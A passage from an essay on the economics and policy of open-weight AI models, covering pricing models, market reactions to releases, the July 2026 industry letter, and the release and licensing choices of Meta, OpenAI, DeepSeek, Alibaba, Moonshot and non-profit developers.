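These strategies suit a company such as Alibaba, which publishes the weights of its Qwen models and also charges customers to run them on its cloud. But the economic model leaves out other hosts and customers who run the weights themselves. If the weights carry a permissive licence, another host can offer the same model for less, so the developer may not be able to be fully open and still charge a high fee. The harvest strategy is more plausible for a developer that publishes tools and documentation but keeps the weights private.

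### How compulsory openness could backfire

To give customers more choice, a government might require every developer to be fully open. This would change nothing when k is 0.1, because the developer is already fully open. When k is 0.2, it would do a lot of good, because the customer would get more published material for the same fee and could then switch to a rival whose model was cheaper to adapt.

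The result is different when k is 0.26. Under full openness the customer will leave even if the developer charges the low fee, so the developer raises the fee from 0.5 to 2.5. The customer's effort in the first period falls from 5.42 to 3.13, even though the model is more open. Xu and colleagues measure welfare as the profits of all three companies plus the benefit to users. Here welfare falls by 13.0 in the first period and rises by 8.4 in the second, a net loss of about 3 percent. They call this an "openness trap".

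The trap depends on the assumption that the customer's experience is useless with any other model. Xu and colleagues relax this assumption by adding a second number for how much the experience also helps with the rival's model. The customer is then harder to keep, so the developer gains less from a low fee. If the developer would not have charged a low fee anyway, the rule cannot take it away. With the values above, the trap disappears once the second number exceeds about 0.005, less than a fiftieth of k.

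Some experience almost certainly carries over, because a company that has written good tests for its coding assistant can run many of them on another model. Even if none did, the trap would occur in this example only when k lay between about 0.257 and 0.267, the highest value the economic model allows. Other hosts would also make the trap less likely, because they would undercut the higher fee that causes the loss. The result is a warning that developers may respond to a rule by changing their prices, but it is a weak argument against requiring them to publish weights.

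Xu and colleagues also describe a case that favours compulsory openness. If entering the market is expensive, a developer may limit what it publishes just enough to make entry unprofitable for the rival, and keep charging the high fee in the second period. With the same parameter values, compulsory openness lets the rival in and raises welfare, even after subtracting the cost of entry.

### What financial markets showed

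If complements matter as much as this reasoning suggests, a strong open release should hurt companies that sell little besides models more than companies that sell products that complement them. Taboga compared share prices around two Chinese releases, DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. The S&P 500 index of American stocks fell 1.5 percent both times, but the share prices of individual companies reacted differently to the two releases.

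| Company | Main business | After R1 (24–27 January 2025) | After Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alphabet (Google) | Advertising and cloud | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | Advertising | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | Online retail and cloud | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | AI models | No figure | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | AI models | No figure | −35.1% |

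The figures for July 2026 fit the prediction. Shares in Zhipu and MiniMax, which also publish open models, fell far more than shares in Alibaba, which has an online shop and a cloud business to fall back on. Zhipu had the highest-scoring open model before Kimi K3, but openness did not protect it from a better open model because it had less to sell besides its models. Futures linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not yet listed, fell by 5.0 and 1.8 percent, but these futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges and are a poor guide.

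Nvidia's fall in January 2025 seems to contradict the prediction, since a good free model ought to increase demand for chips. Taboga attributes the fall to R1's reported cost, not its openness. DeepSeek said training the underlying model cost about $5.6 million, compared with estimates of $79 million for GPT-4, and investors concluded that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought. Kimi K3 brought no such surprise and cost nearly as much to use as its closed competitors.

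Demand for chips then grew anyway. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. On OpenRouter, weekly use of closed models from the four leading American laboratories grew almost fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026, while their share of traffic fell from 64 to 23 percent. Cheaper models may have led people to use more computing in total, but better models and heavy investment would have raised demand too.

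Taboga doesn't claim to have isolated the effect of either release. Companies were publishing quarterly results in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also reacting to renewed conflict between the United States and Iran. The comparison between companies is more informative than any single figure, but it rests on only two episodes.

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) studied many more releases, 23 open and 24 closed between late 2022 and 2025, but used a less direct measure. He tracked US government bond yields, the annual return investors get for lending to the government, from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. An earlier study of mostly closed models had found that yields fell around releases.

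Björkegren found that yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around releases of open ones. Neither a model's test scores nor the country it came from explained this difference. The difference may arise because many ordinary companies borrow money to build on open models, whereas a large technology company can pay for its own closed model out of its profits. Investors might also expect open models to bring faster growth or greater danger.

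The gap between the two kinds of release held up in most of Björkegren's checks, but the rise around open releases was sometimes hard to distinguish from the general trend. The gap may also reflect other differences between the times when companies released open and closed models. His results for the shares of technology companies were too noisy to show whether open releases hurt or helped them. The study suggests that investors distinguish between open and closed models, but it doesn't show who they expect to profit from the difference.

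### The letter of July 2026

American technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter against restrictions on open-weight models, eight days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Other governments had already imposed narrower restrictions than the ban on Chinese models that the US government was reportedly considering. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government imposed a similar ban that July. In the United States, the No Adversarial AI Act would have barred federal agencies, with some exceptions, from buying or using AI from hostile countries, but would not have stopped private companies from using it. Congress had not passed the Act by August 2026.

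Restrictions on Chinese models address two different risks. A person who uses a Chinese company's app sends data to a firm that Chinese law can compel to help the intelligence services. An American company that runs the same model on its own servers sends nothing to China, though the model might still contain censorship or hidden flaws. Taboga therefore recommends rules that distinguish online services from downloaded weights, and sensitive uses from ordinary ones, which a general ban on Chinese weights would not do.

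Most of the letter's claims belong to the benefit argument. The signatories argued that open weights make models easier to adapt, strengthen competition and support American leadership in technology. They also warned that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Willison reads the letter as an attempt to prevent restrictions that the government might justify on safety grounds, and considers that concern reasonable after what had happened to Anthropic's Fable 5. Evidence could support or refute each of the letter's claims, and there is already a fair amount on competition and cost.

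According to Xu and colleagues, the signatories also argued that open weights help customers avoid dependence on one supplier and keep control of the knowledge and abilities they build. This resembles Stallman's argument, but the signatories, several of which sell access to models while withholding the weights, presented control as an advantage of open models and not as something every developer owes its users.

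Published weights let customers keep using a model for as long as they like, but do not guarantee that they can easily leave it. The model by Xu and colleagues suggests that switching to another AI model may still be expensive if customers' experience with the first does not carry over.

The letter's signatories told Washington not to restrict open models too heavily. According to Fortune (2026), they defended open models as a foundation for American leadership. A libertarian would also oppose heavy restrictions, but on grounds of liberty. Because the signatories' argument depends on the consequences of restriction, it would support a restriction shown to strengthen American leadership, which a libertarian would still oppose.

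In their letter, Nvidia and the other signatories credit "early open-source software pioneers" of the 1980s with challenging the belief that software would advance only under companies' tight control. But Stallman, the best-known of those pioneers, rejects the label "open source", and his reasons for sharing software were moral.

### Who signed and what they sell

Fortune counted 25 companies that signed on the first day, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X. By 2 August, according to Willison, 235 organisations had signed. Microsoft, which organised the letter, eventually closed the list at more than 270. Anthropic did not sign, while OpenAI joined within days of the first signatories.

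| Organisation | Position | What it mainly sells | Likely effect of good free models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Signed at once | Chips | More sales, unless the models need far less computing |
| Microsoft | Organised the letter | Software and cloud computing | More cloud customers, but more competition for OpenAI, in which it has invested |
| Meta | Signed at once | Advertising | Cheaper AI for its own apps |
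| Palantir | Signed at once | Data analysis software | A cheaper component for its products |
| Amazon | Signed by 2 August | Online retail and cloud computing | More cloud customers, but more competition for Anthropic and OpenAI, in which it has invested |
| OpenAI | Joined later | Access to closed models | Lower prices or fewer customers |
| Anthropic | Did not sign | Access to closed models | Lower prices or fewer customers |

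Two other signatories also had an interest in signing. Y Combinator invests in start-ups, many of which need cheap models, and the Linux Foundation exists to support open source projects. Only OpenAI seems to have signed against its own interest, since a ban on Chinese open-weight models would have removed some of its cheapest competitors.

There are reasons not to read too much into OpenAI's signature. OpenAI also publishes weaker open models, which a general restriction might have affected. It signed after the angry replies to Dean Ball's post about regulatory risk, so it may have wanted to show that it did not support such a restriction. Signing also left it free to go on selling its closed models as before.

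### What a speaker's interest shows

Nvidia profits when more people run models on its chips, but that does not make the arguments for open models false. A hospital can, for example, adapt a downloaded model without sending its patients' records to anyone. Readers can often check such claims without trusting the person who makes them. The same applies to Anthropic's warnings about open models.

A speaker's interest in a claim matters when a reader has little evidence beyond the speaker's word. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that open weights make the country safer. If a chipmaker would have a 95 percent chance of signing a letter that says so when the claim is true, and a 90 percent chance when it is false, its signature should raise the reader's confidence only to 51 percent. Now suppose a company that loses money from open weights would have a 40 percent chance of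 signing when the claim is true and a 10 percent chance when it is false. Its signature should raise the reader's confidence to 80 percent.

The number of signatures adds less support than it seems to. If 270 organisations signed mostly because they sell or buy something that goes with open models, their agreement reflects a shared interest and makes the safety claim hardly more credible than one such signature would.

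People's interests also affect which facts they mention. A company that sells computing has good reason to point out that open models lower the price of AI, but little reason to add that it may keep part of the saving by charging more for computing. Readers of such a letter need to work out for themselves what it leaves out.

A speaker's interest is most useful for predicting behaviour. In the model by Xu and colleagues, the developer publishes everything when k is 0.1 and withholds most of it when k is 0.2, although openness affects its customer's costs equally in both cases. Likewise, a company that fully believes the letter may stop publishing its best models once it can earn more by keeping them private.

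## What companies release and what they keep

A company gives up very little by signing a letter in favour of open models, so its releases are better evidence of what it is willing to give up. It chooses which models to publish, how soon, which parts, and on what terms. An open licence on the current version does not commit it to publishing the next one.

A developer that wants to protect its income can either publish its best model under a licence that stops others from selling access to it, or publish an older model under Apache 2.0. A customer who compares only the licences would prefer the older model, even though the other is more capable.

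### Sixteen releases without a data recipe

In August 2026 Mozilla compared what sixteen notable open releases included, grading each item as present, partial or gated, or missing. None included the "data recipe", the detailed description of the training data that the Open Source Initiative asks for. The Free Software Foundation considers the Initiative's standard too low.

The result probably holds for well-known commercial releases and not for every open model, since OLMo had passed the initiative's own tests.

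Companies have been more willing to grant permissive licences than to describe their training data. The Open Source Initiative points out that half of the ten most used models in Mozilla's report carry a licence it has approved, though this doesn't mean that the models meet its definition of open source AI. One likely reason is that describing the training data creates risks that a permissive licence does not. Copyright holders can learn from the description that a company used their work, and competitors learn what to collect.

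### Measuring open-washing

Michelle Thorne, an internet policy scholar, coined the term "open-washing" in 2009 for presenting something as open when it is not. In AI, critics usually object to developers calling a model open source after publishing only the weights, or while restricting who may use them. In a 2025 report, the Linux Foundation likens weights alone to a compiled program and says both practices go against the spirit and the definition of open source. The Open Source Initiative has accused Meta of open-washing its Llama models since 2023.

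Zuckerberg has compared Llama to Linux. The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the AI Race* objects that a copyleft licence protected Linux and a worldwide community developed it, whereas Meta wrote Llama's licence itself and keeps the training data. The objection is sound, although Linux's licence never required anyone to publish anything comparable to training data.

In *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse of Radboud University in the Netherlands examined more than 45 models that developers had presented as open. They rated each model as open, partly open or closed on fourteen points. These covered the availability of components such as training data, weights and code, documentation such as scientific papers and data sheets, and ways of using the model.

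Liesenfeld and Dingemanse concluded that many of the models were open-weight at best. Developers most often left out information about training data, and about half gave no more than a generic description of it. Small non-commercial projects did well, while models from Meta and Microsoft ranked near the bottom despite being advertised as open. They also criticised what they called release by blog post, in which a company publishes selected test results instead of a paper that other scientists can examine.

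The separate grades are more useful than a ranking by total score, because very different releases can get the same total. Suppose open counts as one point and partly open as half. A company that publishes two sets of weights, a software package, a programming interface, a model card and a technical report, under a partly open licence, gets 6.5 points out of 14. Another could get the same score with excellent data and documentation but no weights. A libertarian who wants to run models without anyone's permission would find the second release useless, but a researcher looking for the source of a bias might prefer it.

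Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also worried about the European AI Act's exemption for open-source models. If a regulator looked mainly at the licence, a company could qualify for the exemption while keeping nearly everything else secret. They have since turned their comparison into the European Open Source AI Index, a public website that covers newer models and still grades them point by point.

Open-washing is mislabeling, so a company can avoid it by using an accurate label, without publishing anything more. Meta accurately described its October 2026 release as "open-weight" in the announcement, though its chief executive had still used the term "open source" two months earlier.

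### Meta: from Llama to Muse

When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Zuckerberg explained the decision in an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that developers would benefit because they could fine-tune an open model with their own data, run it cheaply and avoid depending on one supplier. He was also unusually frank about Meta's own interests. Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he did not want a rival to have the same power over Meta's AI. He expected outside developers to produce tools that made Llama better. He also argued that releasing the model would not reduce Meta's revenue, because Meta, unlike the closed developers, did not make its money by selling access to models.

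Most of these reasons depend on Meta's circumstances, which changed. In July 2025, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter by Zuckerberg, promised to share the benefits of advanced AI as broadly as possible. It also warned of new safety concerns and said that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

| Date | Model | What Meta published |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Weights, under Meta's own licence |
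| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Weights, under Meta's own licence |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | No weights |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Weights, under Apache 2.0 |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder | No weights |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Weights, under Meta's own licence |

Muse Spark was the first model from Meta's new research group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Outside Meta's own products, only selected partners could use it, in a private preview. Fortune (2026) said this made it even more proprietary than the models Meta's rivals were selling. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. The Next Web (2026) thought the "more candid reading" was commercial, since a company trying to catch up loses an advantage if it publishes its inventions. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported a 6 percent rise in Meta's share price, but investors may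 have liked the model without caring that it was closed.

By July 2026 Meta was selling access to an improved version, Muse Spark 1.1. According to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, Meta charged less than its rivals and could afford to because advertising pays for its research. Zuckerberg complained that other laboratories had "very high margins". The combination of low fees and partial openness resembles the Dominate strategy in Xu and colleagues' model. One of the main reasons Zuckerberg gave in 2024 for releasing models openly had also lost some of its force, because Meta now had sales that a free model could undercut.

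On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg returned to the subject in a much longer essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that society is safest when many people have powerful AI and can check one another. For example, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would become fairer. He considers it most dangerous for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. This resembles the argument from dispersed power and seems to favour publishing Meta's best model, but the essay promises only to "resume releasing some open source models soon".

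Hosted access could satisfy much of Zuckerberg's argument, since everyone could consult a superintelligent lawyer on Meta's servers. But Meta could still withdraw or change the lawyer, so hosted access spreads the use of AI more widely than control over it. Zuckerberg does offer a limit on his own power. Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. This can help prevent a dangerous release, but it does not oblige Meta to publish anything.

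The essay is also less open than its predecessor about how Meta makes money. PPC Land, a marketing news site, found that the word "advertising" does not appear in the essay's 6,542 words, although advertising had brought Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter.

On the same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that can run on a personal computer. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that the weights of a version of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 would follow "in coming weeks". Mozilla must have meant Meta when it wrote in September that a major American laboratory, which it did not name, had returned to open weights over the summer.

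Meta released the larger model on 15 October, more than nine weeks later. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) refers to the "freedom to run advanced models wherever, including at home". Running this model at home takes two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, because it has 816 billion weights. By the time of the release, Meta had brought out Muse Spark 1.3, and days earlier it had unveiled Muse Wonder, a stronger model that it kept closed.

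Lambert found nearly every kind of restriction he had criticised in recent years in the licence of Muse Spark Open:

- Products built on the model must display the words "Built with Muse".
- A company that earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate licence from Meta.
- Users must accept a list of forbidden uses.
- The terms also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether people may safely train other models on them.

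The last condition is hard to reconcile with the August essay, in which Zuckerberg defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. That may be true of small firms, but a large company's lawyers would probably advise it to choose a model with simpler terms.

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said that Meta usually keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, but wants to go on offering good open alternatives (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). There is some evidence for the security reason. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because nobody can add safeguards to a downloaded copy from outside.

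Meta's choice of which model to release doesn't show whether misuse or revenue mattered more. Lambert places Muse Spark Open behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which anyone could already download, so releasing it gave attackers little new and cost Meta few sales. The revenue threshold is more informative because it does a good deal to protect Meta's income but nothing to prevent a cyberattack. A better test will come when another developer's open model overtakes Muse Wonder, because Meta will then have much less reason to keep the weights private if it was mainly worried about misuse.

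Kitson also connects the release with the European exemption for open-source models. Muse Glimmer could qualify because of its Apache licence. The threshold and the forbidden uses probably disqualify Muse Spark Open, whatever regulators conclude about its risks.

### OpenAI: one delay and then a policy

OpenAI had already concluded in private that it would have to share less as AI became more powerful. It first withheld a model on safety grounds in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it released only a version about a twelfth of the size. It published larger versions in May and August, while it and outside researchers looked for signs of misuse. That August, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy of the full model, which they said had taken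 about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI published the original in November and said it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far.

In this case OpenAI's conduct matched its stated reason. It held the model back because it was worried, looked at the evidence and then released it. The copy from Brown also showed how short such a delay can be when a model is cheap to reproduce.

In 2020 OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-3, offering it only through its servers. It gave three reasons: sales would pay for further research, small companies could not have run such a large model themselves, and OpenAI could cut off people who misused it. It did not follow this with a staged release of the weights. By 2023 OpenAI was also withholding information it had once published routinely. Its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition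 and safety.

If misuse had been the only obstacle, OpenAI could have published GPT-3's weights once much stronger models were free to download, because doing so would have added almost no risk. It would probably have lost little money, too. A company used to keeping its models private may see no reason to release an old one.

The next change came after DeepSeek's success with R1. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in an online discussion that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, though he said that not all his colleagues agreed and that a new approach was not the company's highest priority. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two language models with about 117 billion and 21 billion weights, under Apache 2.0. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger model, which it kept closed.

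OpenAI released gpt-oss under permissive terms but did not publish the training data, the training code or the base models, which are the versions a developer has not yet trained to follow instructions. Researchers often want base models because they are easier to adapt to unexpected uses.

OpenAI did take one precaution that Seger and colleagues had recommended for open models. Before publishing the larger model's weights, it fine-tuned a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and computer security, and concluded that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. The value of this test depends on OpenAI's engineers being at least as skilled as an attacker.

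In October 2025 OpenAI added gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that sort online content by rules the customer writes. They are useful to website moderators but do not compete with a general assistant. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives a timeline of the most important open-weight models since 2023, which includes no OpenAI model after gpt-oss. Altman's remark led to a release, but it did not change which models OpenAI keeps for itself.

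### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek and the hedge fund that paid for it, gave his reasons in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. He thought secrecy protects a company only temporarily when a technology changes so fast, and pointed out that it had not stopped others from catching up with OpenAI. He saw the experience of a company's staff as its lasting advantage. He said DeepSeek lost little by publishing, and that talented engineers enjoyed seeing others follow their work. He called openness more a matter of culture than of commerce, and said DeepSeek would not become closed.

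DeepSeek has largely kept to this. It released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence and expressly allowed people to train other models on its outputs, a permission that Meta's latest licence leaves in doubt. A month later it published some of the code it uses to train and run models efficiently. It was still releasing weights in 2026, including those of V4-Pro. It has not released its training data, but Liang's reasons do not require it to, because they concern recruitment and reputation, which papers and weights serve well enough. Those reasons would also be less persuasive if DeepSeek depended entirely on income from its models.

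Alibaba's cloud business gives it a more familiar commercial motive. The company has published Qwen models in many sizes, most of them under Apache 2.0. People had published more than 150,000 modified versions by August 2026, according to Hugging Face figures cited by Xu and colleagues. UC Today, a business technology site, reports that Qwen overtook Llama in February 2026 as the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, with 942 million downloads to Llama's 476 million.

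In 2025 Alibaba offered two of its strongest models, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, only as hosted services. One would expect this of a company that uses free models to attract customers for its cloud. A developer can learn to work with a small Qwen model for free and later pay Alibaba to use a large one.

The Chinese government also encourages open releases. UC Today cites Mozilla's view that this is industrial policy intended to spread Chinese models abroad and make China less dependent on American technology. Official approval is valuable to any company in China, so it is hard to tell how much these developers would have published without the government's encouragement.

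Companies short of computing power have another practical reason to release a model's weights. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them. It still planned to release the weights within the month. Scientific American explains that this lets other companies run the model on their own processors, so it can spread much further than Moonshot's servers would allow. American developers with large data centres have less need to do this.

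The drawback is that the other companies then collect the money. Mozilla estimated in July 2026 that open models accounted for about a third of AI use but only 4 percent of revenue. Moonshot has responded through its licences. It released an earlier model, Kimi K2, in July 2025 under the MIT licence, with the added requirement that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name prominently.

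Even this modest condition caused confusion. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, a message to the Open Source Initiative's mailing list, Duan (2025) asked whether the condition would apply to someone who used Kimi to clean up a dataset and then trained a different model on the result. It was also unclear how to count monthly users when the licence lets people pass the model on under their own licences. Lambert says almost nobody complies with such naming rules.

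By the time of Kimi K3, developers wanted payment as well as attribution. Lambert, using Moonshot as an example, reports that several prominent developers of open models now set revenue thresholds so that they can negotiate a share of what large hosts earn from reselling access. Small companies are unaffected, but a host that has to pay the developer will pass some of the cost on to its customers. If these agreements bring in enough money to train the next model, customers may still be better off than if the developer stopped making models or closed them.

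### Software companies that changed their licences

Makers of ordinary software faced this problem earlier. Several start-ups became popular by giving a program away. Large cloud companies then sold those programs as a service, so the start-ups changed the licence for new versions.

| Company and program | Change of licence | Rival version | What the company did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic, Elasticsearch | January 2021, from Apache 2.0 to restrictive terms | OpenSearch, started by Amazon | Added an open source licence in 2024 |
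| HashiCorp, Terraform | August 2023, from a copyleft licence to restrictive terms | OpenTofu, started by companies that used Terraform | Kept the new terms; IBM bought the company in 2025 |
| Redis, Redis | March 2024, from a permissive licence to restrictive terms | Valkey, supported by Amazon, Google and Oracle | Added an open source licence in May 2025 |

HashiCorp's Terraform lets engineers set up cloud servers by writing a description of what they want. The company complained that some vendors profited from its work without contributing to it. It switched to a licence that still let people read and change the code, but not use it in a product that competed with HashiCorp's own. Within weeks, firms that depended on Terraform had copied the last version under the old licence and begun developing it themselves. The Linux Foundation took over their version in September 2023, and its first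 stable release followed in January 2024.

Redis makes a fast database that many websites use for temporary data. Its rival appeared about a week after Redis changed its licence. Fourteen months later, Redis returned to open source by offering the Affero GPL, the copyleft licence that also covers hosted services, as one of three licences.

Two of these three companies partly reversed their decision, which suggests that the ability to copy a program and keep developing it does restrain its owner. But ordinary users could not have done this alone. The copies of Elasticsearch and Redis succeeded so quickly because Amazon and other large companies assigned engineers to them to protect their own hosting businesses.

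A model's users are in a weaker position. When Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, Llama 4 remained available on the old terms, as the old versions of Terraform had, but outsiders could not continue its development from the weights alone. Users could fine-tune Llama 4, which would gradually fall behind, or switch to a different family such as Qwen. They are therefore protected mainly by other developers who still publish good models, and they would lose that protection if all of those developers stopped doing so at about the same time.

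A model developer also doesn't have to announce a licence change, because it can introduce a new product under a new name, as Meta did. HashiCorp, by contrast, changed the terms of a program its customers were already using, and they protested at once.

### OLMo and Apertus

Two developers that do not depend on selling models publish far more. Ai2, a non-profit institute founded by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, has released several generations of OLMo language models since February 2024. Each comes with its weights, training data, training code and copies of the model saved during training. Lambert, who worked on OLMo at Ai2, calls OLMo open source and describes Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi as open weights.

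When a developer releases training data as well as weights, users can search the data for possible sources of a model's answers, which they can't do with the weights alone. In April 2025, Ai2 introduced OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages in the training data that contain the same words as the model's answer. A user can check whether the model may have copied a newspaper article or picked up a false claim from a particular website, though a match does not prove that the passage caused the answer.

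The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They published the weights under Apache 2.0, together with the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data. The data covers more than a thousand languages, including Swiss German and Romansh, which commercial developers have little reason to serve. The developers also removed pages from websites that had asked AI companies not to collect their content, including pages collected before the request. Developers have a strong incentive to take such care when outsiders can inspect their data.

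These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The largest version of OLMo 3, released in November 2025, has 32 billion weights, about a twenty-fifth as many as Muse Spark Open. Their developers also have less to train on, because they exclude material they are not allowed to use or publish. Under the freedom-based argument, these models are still the better releases, but a customer who only wants good answers will often choose a different model.

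Developers of open models still need money for processors. Swiss taxpayers fund Apertus through the universities and the supercomputing centre. Ai2 began with Allen's money, and in August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million of support for its open models, slightly more than half of it from Nvidia. So even a non-profit developer relies partly on a company that sells a complement to its models. If either sponsor withdrew, Ai2 might have to stop making new versions, but another institution with enough processors could continue from the published data and code.

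## Whether openness weakens or strengthens corporate control

Ai2 publishes nearly everything it makes, yet Nvidia pays for part of its work and Hugging Face distributes its files. Ai2 (2026) announced in August that Hugging Face was roughly tripling Ai2's storage on its website, to nearly two petabytes. Even a very open developer and the people who use its models can therefore depend on companies that own processors and servers. For this reason, some critics doubt that publishing models disperses power, as many defenders of openness hope it will.

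### What a release leaves in the same hands

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known version of this criticism in the journal *Nature* in 2024. Whittaker is president of the foundation behind the messaging service Signal, and West works at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes the premise from an earlier version of their paper, which is that AI depends on "specialized and costly resources" held by a few large technology companies. The argument goes roughly as follows:

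1. An open model can bring three benefits: outsiders can inspect it, reuse it and build on it.
2. To get much out of these benefits, people also need computing power, data, development tools, and workers to label examples and rate answers.
3. A few companies control most of these resources.
4. A release hands over the model but leaves the other resources where they were.
5. So a release need not redistribute power, and it can even strengthen a company that profits from outsiders' work.

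Suppose a regional newspaper downloads a model and fine-tunes it to summarise council meetings. Nobody can then withdraw the model or secretly change it, which is a gain. But the newspaper still rents processors from a large cloud company and uses software that other large companies maintain. If it wants a better model next year, it has to wait for someone else to train one.

The third step is more convincing for some resources than for others. Few companies can afford the computing power to train a leading model, but many can hire people to rate answers, and anyone can collect public web pages. The conclusion is only that a release *need not* redistribute power, so one start-up that prospers with a free model does not refute it. Widder, Whittaker and West make the stronger claim that companies use talk of openness to increase their power, for instance by seeking lighter regulation. That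 claim requires evidence about what happens after releases.

### PyTorch, Android and the cloud

Meta's toolkit PyTorch shows how a company can benefit from software that anyone may copy. Researchers learn PyTorch at university and write their experiments in it. If Meta's engineers use it too, Meta can adopt those experiments with little rewriting and hire people who already know the tools. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) quotes Zuckerberg making much the same point about companies that standardise on Meta's software. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) says that controlling such a platform also lets its owners shape the designs, working methods and tests that the whole field uses by default.

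Google had a more direct commercial interest in its toolkit, TensorFlow. Widder, Whittaker and West, whom Foster quotes, point out that Google made TensorFlow work easily with the special processors in its cloud. Developers who used it built systems that "like Lego, snap into place" with the company's own.

In 2022 Meta gave up sole control of PyTorch. According to Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022), the new foundation's governing body would represent AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The PyTorch Foundation's *Governing Board* page now also lists a director from Huawei. So Meta lost some power, but mostly to other large companies that sell chips, cloud computing or both. PyTorch's users can still copy the code and develop their own version, which limits what the board can impose on them.

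Android, Google's phone operating system, runs on about 70 percent of the world's smartphones, according to The Regulatory Review. Google publishes Android's core under the Apache 2.0 licence, so any manufacturer may change it. But most customers also expect Google's app store and maps, which are proprietary. For years, Google's contract for these apps required manufacturers to promise not to sell any device with a version of Android that Google had not approved. The European Commission found that this promise had kept several large manufacturers from selling devices with Amazon's version, and in July 2018 it fined Google €4.34 billion for this and other restrictions.

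A model developer could copy this strategy by publishing weights while keeping the best search tools, memory and software for agents on its own servers. It would probably have less success than Google, because many phone apps stop working properly without Google's services, whereas a customer can send the same prompt to almost any language model.

Cloud companies can gain from open models without training a leading one themselves. Amazon's Bedrock service offers models from Meta, DeepSeek and others, and Foster notes that customers can connect them to Amazon's other services with a single click. A customer can switch models within minutes, but to leave Amazon it would have to move its data and much of its other software. Foster calls computing power a "choke point" because whoever controls it has power over everyone who needs it.

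This choke point gives companies less control when customers have more alternatives. Sixteen hosts were offering DeepSeek-V3 in September 2025, so no single host had a monopoly. However, most hosts need similar chips. Hugging Face (2026) reports that developers optimise most open models for Nvidia's processors, although support for AMD's is growing and some Chinese developers now support domestic chips. Competition among hosts therefore protects customers from any one cloud company better than it protects them from Nvidia.

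### How developers shape the firms that build on their models

Economists use the term "value chain" for the series of companies that turn raw materials into a finished product. A clothing brand may pay a factory to sew its shirts but keep the design and marketing, which earn more, and dictate the factory's standards. Foster, of the University of Manchester, analyses open AI as a similar relationship. But a model developer hands over something expensive and valuable, often for free, so the usual explanation that companies outsource low-value work does not fit. Foster argues that openness helps developers reach other goals, such as setting industry standards.

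He distinguishes five relationships between developers or hosts and the firms that use their AI.

| Relationship | What the firm receives | What keeps it dependent | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Finished software with AI inside | The supplier keeps most of the expertise | John Deere's farm machinery, Procore's construction software |
| Captive platform | Paid access to a hosted model | The provider controls the model and the terms | GPT-5, Gemini |
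| Open platform | A choice of models on one company's servers | The host controls the computing power | Amazon Bedrock, Hugging Face |
| Controlled openness | Weights it can run and change | Licence conditions, missing data and the cost of training a successor | Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral |
| Openness | Weights, data and tools under permissive terms | Mainly its own lack of skill and processors | BLOOM, EleutherAI's models |

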